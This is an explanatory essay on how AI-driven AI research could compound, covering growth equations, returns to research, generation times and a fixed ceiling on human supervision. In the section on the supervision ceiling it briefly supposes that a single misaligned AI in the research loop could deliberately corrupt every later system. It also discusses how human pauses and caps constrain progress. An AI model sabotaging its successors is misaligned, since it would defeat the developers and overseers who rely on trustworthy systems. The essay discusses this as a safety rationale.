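# How fast AI-driven AI improvement could compound, and what a fixed limit on human supervision changes

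## The idea of AI that speeds up its own improvement

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI fast enough that progress keeps accelerating. For most of its history the idea was a thought experiment. By late 2026 AI systems write much of the code for their successors and run many of the experiments, so the debate is now about how strong the feedback is and how long it can last. Much depends on the people who still direct and check the work, because they do not get faster as AI systems become more capable.

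### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones.

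The conclusion needs more than that. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good left the repetition implicit: the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Repetition makes ability rise, but the rise need not accelerate. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Each machine designs a better one, as Good required, but no machine ever scores above 120. Or suppose each gain is 10 points, but each design takes twice as long to find as the one before. Ability then rises without limit, but ever more slowly.

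So Good needed a premise about how the gains and delays change from round to round. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed one, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Even if this is true, it covers only the size of each step, not how long the step takes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, describes a similar gap in engineering, where a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. For example, a model that learns to answer medical questions more accurately does not necessarily get better at designing models.

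Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate up to superintelligence. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on research at the AI company Anthropic. Davidson then became much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second.

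### Two older informal models

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) recast Good's question as one about returns, asking how much more thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key number for the reactor was k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

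Yudkowsky sketched three cases for AI. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", because each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion" that resembles the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. If k is far above 1, the result is an explosion. To support this last case, he argued that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or bigger brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own algorithms.

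Yudkowsky disclaimed any argument by analogy, but the reactor shows how much a delay can slow growth. Its k, the multiplication per round, was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The reaction needed a small share of neutrons that emerged late, from the decay of fission products, to keep growing. If k had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Since k is the same in both cases, the delay accounts for the whole difference.

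Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) models the rate of change in intelligence as "optimization power", the effort applied to improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort doubles while resistance triples, improvement slows to two thirds of its former rate. Bostrom expected effort to climb steeply after a "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He also expected resistance to fall or hold steady when the system was around human level. He therefore thought the transition to superintelligence was more likely to take days, months or years than decades.

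The formula is true by definition, so its predictions depend on how its two terms change. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group commentary on the chapter, gives an example of how far a project can be from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time. Its next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which makes the feedback loop negligible. The commentary also reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thinking will soon be limited by slower processes. Human review is one such process.

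### The research loop in late 2026

At a leading AI company, the loop works roughly like this. People choose a goal, and AI agents write the code, run the experiments and propose changes. People then decide which results to believe and which changes to accept. The company trains a new model with the accepted changes, tests it, and uses it in the next round.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers mostly direct and review its work. Claude is also strong at running experiments towards a target that someone else has set. In a standing test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026.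 A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Agents can also take on larger pieces of research. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and measured progress as the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

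Choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to drop an approach are still largely human work. AI's progress in these areas is harder to judge. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models to propose the next step instead. Its best model in April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time, so the 64% mostly shows that models can improve on human mistakes.

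Evidence from November 2026 on newer models is similar. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

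### Terms for the loop and its speed

One pass through the loop is a *generation*, and the calendar time it takes is the *generation time*. If a company starts using a model for research in January and the model's successor takes over in July, the generation time is six months. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions. Loops of different lengths run at the same time, since a company can change the software around a model much sooner than it can bring out a better chip.

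*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method gets the same test results with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute. The product is useful because increasing computing power takes factories and electricity, while efficiency comes from research, which AI can do.

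*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI capability rises once AI does much or all of AI research. Progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace might take one year in a fast takeoff and eight in a slow one.

*Research uplift* is how many times faster researchers' own work goes with AI help. It is easy to confuse with *overall acceleration*, which is how many times faster AI capability itself improves and is normally much smaller. In a ten-week project, for example, a researcher might spend six weeks on their own work and four waiting for computers to finish training runs. An uplift of four would cut the six weeks to one and a half, so the project would take five and a half weeks and go about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinite uplift would leave the four weeks of waiting, so the project could never go more than 2.5 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science,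 which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace.

Real figures show a similar gap. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of capability progress had risen only about twofold, with a wide range around that figure.

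### Two measures of capability

METR tracks how fast AI is improving with a *time horizon*, measured in human working time. It has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model needs. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since added much longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming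 harder to measure.

The measure's main weakness is that it relies on tasks a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that scores drop substantially when graders judge work as a whole rather than relying on automatic checks.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score, because any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind it, which places the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale, so that overlapping results link old models to new ones. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166. Differences between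 scores are meaningful, as is the number of points the best models gain per year, but the scale can't show that one model is 10% more capable than another. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks, which developers can train for. The two models with the highest ECI scores were among those that failed Epoch's employee standard.

When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to four doublings, a factor of 16. Steady progress on the ECI thus means exponential progress in time horizons, so whether AI progress counts as "linear" depends on the measure. Researchers therefore look for a change in slope as a sign of acceleration.

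### Three kinds of growth

The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and grows in three ways.

| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 1 each year) | Exponential (doubles each year) | Super-exponential (the yearly multiplier itself doubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 |

All three columns fit Good's description of machines that keep getting better. They are identical after one year, and after two, measurement noise could still make the first and second hard to tell apart. Super-exponential growth eventually outpaces every exponential. Singular growth, its extreme form, reaches infinity at a finite date. The last column is not singular, since its value is finite in every year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; researchers use singular models to describe a stretch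 of the curve before some limit applies.

### The human-supervision ceiling

Human attention may limit how fast AI can improve itself. A *human-supervision ceiling* is a limit on how fast people can direct, check or approve improvements, and it does not rise as AI improves. Ten reviewers who can each approve five changes a week can approve at most fifty between them, whether AI agents propose fifty or five thousand, though the reviewers may get better changes to choose from.

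Sometimes the ceiling is unavoidable because no machine does the job well enough. If AI cannot tell a promising research direction from a dead end, a person has to, and the research cannot proceed until they do. This kind of ceiling lasts until the technology improves. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires.

People can also choose to keep a ceiling after machines can do the work. Ord lists several ways to do this, including meaningful human control, a cap on how much capability may rise per month, and compulsory pauses at set levels. Ord considers them partly because a single misaligned AI in the loop could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. A chosen ceiling lasts only as long as people keep to it, and competition makes that harder. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other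 leading developers verifiably did the same, and warns that otherwise the least cautious developers might catch up.

Human review can limit the speed of AI development because it is needed in practice or because a policy requires it. A growth model represents both as a step whose speed stays fixed, but in practice one can turn into the other. Human code review became an unplanned bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produced code faster than people could read it. The company now also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Anthropic has a practical need for human reviewers while the tool misses the other two thirds. If the tool came to miss fewer bugs than human reviewers do, keeping them would be a policy choice.

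## The growth equation and the condition for acceleration

Good's argument needed a rule for how gains and delays change from one round to the next. Most recent models use one from growth economics. Its two exponents measure how much researchers hinder each other and how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, the relative size of these exponents determines whether progress accelerates.

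### Jones's law of idea production

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow at a faster rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (1995) argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. In Jones's alternative, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows, not on how much research is under way. At its centre is a law for the production of ideas:

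rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the economy's stock of technology in Jones's model and algorithmic efficiency in models of AI. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that represents how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for the effort lost when people working on the same problems at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and ten times as many make it about four times as fast.

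The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is δ × L^λ / A^β. If β = 0.5 and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. The staff may still make larger improvements in absolute terms, because they have better tools, but the improvements shrink as a percentage of A.

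*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern across industries, products and firms. The density of computer chips has kept doubling, but by the time of the paper, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Steady exponential progress therefore requires a growing workforce. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rate of A gradually falls towards zero. If λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the number of researchers doubles every year, A settles into a pace of 1.2 doublings a year, because 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. This ratio, λ/β, is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

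### When AI does the research

A human workforce can't double every year for long, but an AI workforce might. Ord explains the substitution that recent models use. The amount of AI labour is the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so L = compute × A. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Putting this into Jones's law gives:

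rate of change of A = δ × compute^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^(1+λ−β)

Here k combines everything that stays fixed, including the computing power. The new exponent on A is the feedback exponent, m = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when m is above 1, or equivalently when λ is larger than β and r = λ/β is above 1.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling A makes further progress harder, and keeping the growth rate steady would take about 1.8 times as much research labour. But doubling A also doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough, so growth speeds up. If β is 0.75 instead, keeping the rate steady would take about 2.4 times as much labour. The workforce still only doubles, so growth slows down.

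Each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the previous one. In the case with β = 0.5, m is 1.1, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next two take 5.6 and 5.2 months. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. The model reaches infinity after about 15 times the first doubling time, or seven and a half years.

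In the case with β = 0.75, m is 0.85 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 6.7 and 7.4 months. The value of A still rises without limit, but more slowly than any exponential.

The table shows how long each case takes, in multiples of the first doubling time. All three columns use λ = 0.6, and the middle one is the borderline case of exact exponential growth.

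| Doublings of A | Total gain | β = 0.5 (m = 1.1) | β = 0.6 (m = 1) | β = 0.75 (m = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 4.4 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 11.2 | 20 | 63.9 |
| Unlimited | infinite | 14.9 | never | never |

The three cases differ by much only after A has risen a lot, and λ and β may not stay constant over that range.

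A one-off increase in computing power changes k but not m. If a company doubles its research compute once, progress at any given level of A becomes about 1.5 times as fast, but if each doubling of A was taking longer than the last, it still will. Computing power can change that only if it keeps growing.

Authors in this literature use the letter r for both quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent on A, here called m, while Eth and Davidson, whose argument comes next, use it for the returns to research. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so confusing them does not change whether a forecast shows acceleration, but it can badly distort the predicted speed. For example, if the returns to research are 3 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. Someone who mistook the 3 for the exponent would conclude that each doubling takes only 25% as long.

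Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because A measures how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are. It could therefore understate what happens if AI also makes its successors more intelligent. It could also overstate the speed, because the substitution L = compute × A leaves out time spent waiting for a person or an experiment. Acceleration leads to an infinite A at a finite date because the equation assumes that growth depends on a fixed power of A. Ord shows that if the rate of change is A × log(A) instead, A outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date.

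### Eth and Davidson's argument from returns to research

People who doubt an intelligence explosion often point out that factories and chips take years to build. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips. This matters for policy because many proposed AI rules use computing power as their trigger. If better software alone were enough, those rules would soon miss the most capable systems.

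A toy model starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. If the first doubling takes two papers, the next six and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the first doubling still takes two papers but each later one takes only 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers, which doubles each time, and slows if it grows faster.

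Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson count gains in ability as well as efficiency. A gain in ability counts as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This partly answers Ord's complaint that the equation leaves out intelligence, but it also makes "software" harder to measure before AI is doing the research.

Eth and Davidson's central point is that r can be estimated in advance, while people still do the research, by counting how many times software has doubled for each doubling of cumulative human effort. If AI then takes over all the work and returns stay the same, the measured r shows whether progress will accelerate. They thought r was probably above 1, with wide uncertainty.

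The argument depends on returns staying the same through a complete change of workforce. Eth and Davidson give reasons to expect a stable relationship, such as the steady percentage by which the costs of many technologies have fallen with each doubling of cumulative production. But they call most of their reasoning speculative or indirect, and they say this formula is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis. They also expect r to fall eventually, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different algorithms. Long training runs and a shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress, though Eth and Davidson think developers might find ways around both.

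Full automation would also bring a jump in speed that does not depend on r. The computing power used to train a leading model can then run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands by Eth and Davidson's 2025 estimate. They guessed that this extra labour might cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

They give an example in which software doubles in the first month. If r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold within a year, which they considered roughly comparable to the total yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, including the gains from more hardware. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

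These figures assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), which exaggerates both the acceleration when r is above 1 and the slowdown when r is below 1. With r = 1.2, the model reaches infinity after about nine times the first doubling time if λ = 1, and after about 15 times if λ = 0.6, as in the worked case above. Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI systems than among people because copies can share information more easily.

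Exact exponential growth would need r to equal 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth close to exponential by putting up barriers when progress felt too fast and removing them when it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unlike a fixed ceiling on supervision, this human limit would change with the pace of AI.

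### Multiplying and adding the loops

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition so that it also covers a company where people and AI share the work. Its basic tool is the *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

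A simple model of AI research has two feedback loops. In the direct loop, existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find new ones. This is the only loop in Jones's law, where its strength is 1 − β. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.3%, the core loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Both loops operate at once, so their strengths add. With β = 0.75, the direct loop contributes 0.25 and the total is 0.85, the same as m in the slowing case. If AI became useful for more of the research, so that 1% more capability sped up improvement by 0.4%, the core loop would rise to 0.8 and the total to 1.05.

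When the total is above 1, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration* because it needs no growth in human labour or computing power from outside the loop. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Progress can also speed up for a while because companies hire more people and buy more chips, but that would not meet their condition.

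A company could meet the condition while still employing human researchers, if AI sped up discovery enough. Even a company that had automated all its research could fall short if new ideas became harder to find at a fast enough rate. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the elasticities can change, for instance if people remain necessary for some tasks and become the scarce input. A total above 1 today may therefore fall to 1 or below by next year.

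They also rearrange the condition into three factors that researchers could try to measure. Progress in algorithmic efficiency is self-sustaining if the following product is above 1:

returns to research (r) × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

Eth and Davidson's condition is the special case in which the last two factors multiply to 1, because a doubling of software is by definition worth a doubling of the AI workforce. In general, the last two factors can offset a low or high r. Acceleration requires their product to be above 0.83 if r = 1.2, and above 1.25 if r = 0.8. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore not enough to show that today's partly automated research is accelerating by itself. Using the general condition, Cunningham and colleagues calculated a tentative threshold of 15% more research productivity per ECI point.

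### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which affect the wider economy. The core feedback loop depends only on narrow capabilities. AI could speed up its own development by continuing to get better at optimising training code, without becoming much better at running a business or treating patients.

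Broad capabilities also accelerate only if enough of each algorithmic gain reaches them. Suppose the loops add up to 1.1, so algorithmic progress is accelerating, but each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the benefit that broad capabilities get from the next gain by 0.2%. Subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 leaves 0.9, which is below 1, so broad capabilities would keep improving, but at a falling rate, while algorithmic progress accelerated.

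Cunningham and colleagues think this is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, whereas other practical skills may depend on data that is hard to collect. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, including software development and much of mathematics. The evidence from 2026 is fairly consistent with this view. Claude excels at speeding up training code, but no model in Hong's trial met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

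Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning after its release. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

The distinction also matters for supervision. Software can check whether training code runs faster, so a narrow loop could run with little human judgement. People are harder to replace where success is difficult to define. Acceleration might therefore begin in the part of AI research that needs the least human attention and slow down when it reaches the rest.

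### Growth spurts

AI is also likely to help with some parts of building a model more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this unevenness can produce a *growth spurt*, a period of self-sustaining acceleration that ends on its own.

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, total computing use falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Even a millionfold improvement would not quite double overall efficiency, because the other process would still use 50 units.

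The feedback weakens as AI improves the process it can help with. At the start, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, another 1% raises it by only about 0.09%, because the process now accounts for 5 of the remaining 55 units. The core loop weakens in proportion, so the spurt fades unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI research can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

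On this account, a burst of fast progress is weak evidence of a long intelligence explosion. Knowing which algorithms were improving would help in judging whether the progress will last. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster. Testing new model architectures takes more. If AI began to speed up work on those too, the acceleration would be more likely to last.

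### Chips, data and investment

The models above hold computing power and data fixed, but AI can help increase both. It can help engineers design better chips and factories produce more of them. Companies can also spend revenue from AI on chips and data centres, and the use of AI generates data for further training.

Cunningham and colleagues note that the investment loop can operate within a single company as well as across an economy. A developer with a better model earns more or attracts more investors, buys more computing power and trains an even better model. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. The loop could speed up AI progress well before AI has much effect on national output.

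When several quantities grow at once, adding up the loops that lead back to algorithmic efficiency is no longer enough, because chips and data also accumulate, each at its own pace. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived a general condition for networks of research sectors that improve one another. A simple version needs only two sectors, software and hardware. The numbers here are invented, except that the software sector uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75 from the slowing case above.

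| | Effect on the rate of software improvement | Effect on the rate of hardware improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | +0.85% | +0.2% |
| 1% more hardware | +0.6% | +0.5% |

Neither sector could accelerate alone, since 0.85 and 0.5 are both below 1, but each also helps the other. If software improves by 1% and hardware by 0.355%, the rate of software improvement rises by 0.85% + 0.6 × 0.355%, or 1.063%. The rate of hardware improvement rises by 0.2% + 0.5 × 0.355%, or about 0.377%. Each increase is about 1.063 times the sector's initial gain, so both sectors' growth rates rise.

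That multiplier, 1.063, is the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table. When a mix of gains comes back in the same proportions, the factor by which it has grown or shrunk is an eigenvalue, and the dominant eigenvalue is the largest such factor. Growth accelerates if it is above 1, which extends the rule for a single loop to a whole network. If better software helped hardware research by 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the dominant eigenvalue would be about 0.98 and growth would slow down.

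Davidson and colleagues include an economic feedback loop as well as the technological ones, because higher output pays for more research. Growth in their model becomes explosive when the combined strength of the loops overcomes the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the model reached infinity within six years.

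Such a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter because, as in the two-sector example, software that falls only slightly short of accelerating by itself needs only modest help from hardware. The six-year figure depends on the trends behind the simulation continuing. Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. A permanent human step might violate that condition.

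Investment can have a similar effect. In the slowing case, if AI capability rises in proportion to effective compute and a company expands its training and research compute together, growth becomes self-sustaining when each 1% of extra capability raises the company's budget by more than about 0.11%. This threshold comes from a formula that Cunningham and colleagues derive from the eigenvalue condition. It is low partly because the formula assumes that computing power rises in proportion to spending. A shortage of chips or electricity would raise the threshold.

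Passing the threshold does not indicate how soon the acceleration would become noticeable. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. A data centre needs land, power, equipment and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. People outside an AI company can therefore limit the hardware and investment loops, but they have much less influence over a software loop that runs on chips the company already owns.

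## Why the time per generation matters

Even a software loop takes time, because a company has to train and test each new model before using it for research. The growth equation omits this delay, so in it a gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. This simplification matters little when the loop is short. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, so the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a listener may hear a smooth increase. Steps in AI development can last months or years, which is long enough to change what kinds of growth are possible.

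### When a smooth model reaches infinity

Ord first works out when a smooth model of any form reaches infinity. If A grows at a rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up these times gives:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level of A to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite, provided f(A) stays above zero. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, reaching level A from the same start takes log(A) units of time. The logarithm has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

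If f(A) is a power of A, growth can't fall between these two outcomes. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity and that moving the exponent closer to 1 only postpones it. With an exponent of 1.01, the model reaches infinity after 100 units of time instead of one. He also found functions that lie between the two outcomes. If f(A) = A × (1 + log A), growth is far faster than exponential but never singular, although squaring the bracket produces a singularity again.

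Ord's example, A × log(A), behaves in the same way. It produces double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A rises from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after. Each doubling of A is quicker than the last, but the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so their total grows without limit. With a power above 1, the total is finite.

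Such a function could arise if A counts AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made a similar argument in 2003, partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow. A little duplicated effort or a slight rise in difficulty would push a smooth model out of it. The range is much wider when improvements arrive in rounds.

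### Rounds that keep getting shorter

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff asked what would happen if machines joined the research that makes computers cheaper. In Ord's version, the AIs doing the research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

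Suppose no round can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think. The first four rounds still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later round also takes three months. The table compares computing speed, starting from 1, with and without this floor. In the last column, the gains also grow, with the fifth round doubling speed, the sixth tripling it, the seventh quadrupling it, and so on.

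| Years elapsed | No floor | Three-month floor, each round doubles speed | Three-month floor, growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 11,520 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | about 58 million |

The floor removes the singularity because it allows only four rounds a year, and a finite number of finite gains has a finite result. A floor of one day or even one second would also remove it. If each round is a doubling, growth settles into an exponential of 16-fold a year. Growth outpaces every exponential if the gains themselves keep growing, but the result remains finite at every date.

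Solomonoff's own model was smooth. He assumed that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, and that the cost fell at a rate proportional to the size of the whole research community, human and artificial. As computing got cheaper, a fixed budget bought more artificial researchers each year. If the budget was large enough to match the human community within a year at the starting price, the model reached infinity (the singularity) after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget, it took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, it took 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

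Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down as the date approached. But he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least 100-fold in about 11 years.

### The two conditions for a singularity

Ord proves that, whatever the length of each generation and the size of its gains, growth is singular exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition.

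Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with more than 600 digits. There is still no singularity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A. This growth is singular, with A reaching infinity after about 100 years.

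The same two examples show that the word "singular" is a poor guide to speed. In the singular case, A has gained only about 14 after a million generations, or about 13 years. The case without a singularity passes that level in three generations.

Treating rounds as smooth growth can produce a singularity, even though growth in rounds stays finite at any finite time. For example, suppose again that f(A) = A², with A starting at 1. The smooth model reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead lasts one unit and adds A² at the end, A has only reached 2 by then, and the next four rounds take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442.

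Doubling times can mislead in a similar way. Suppose every generation takes six months, and they multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256 in turn. The average doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, then to about three weeks. This looks like Solomonoff's sequence of halving rounds, but the generation time has not changed, so no singularity is possible. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

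### Four phases of an explosion

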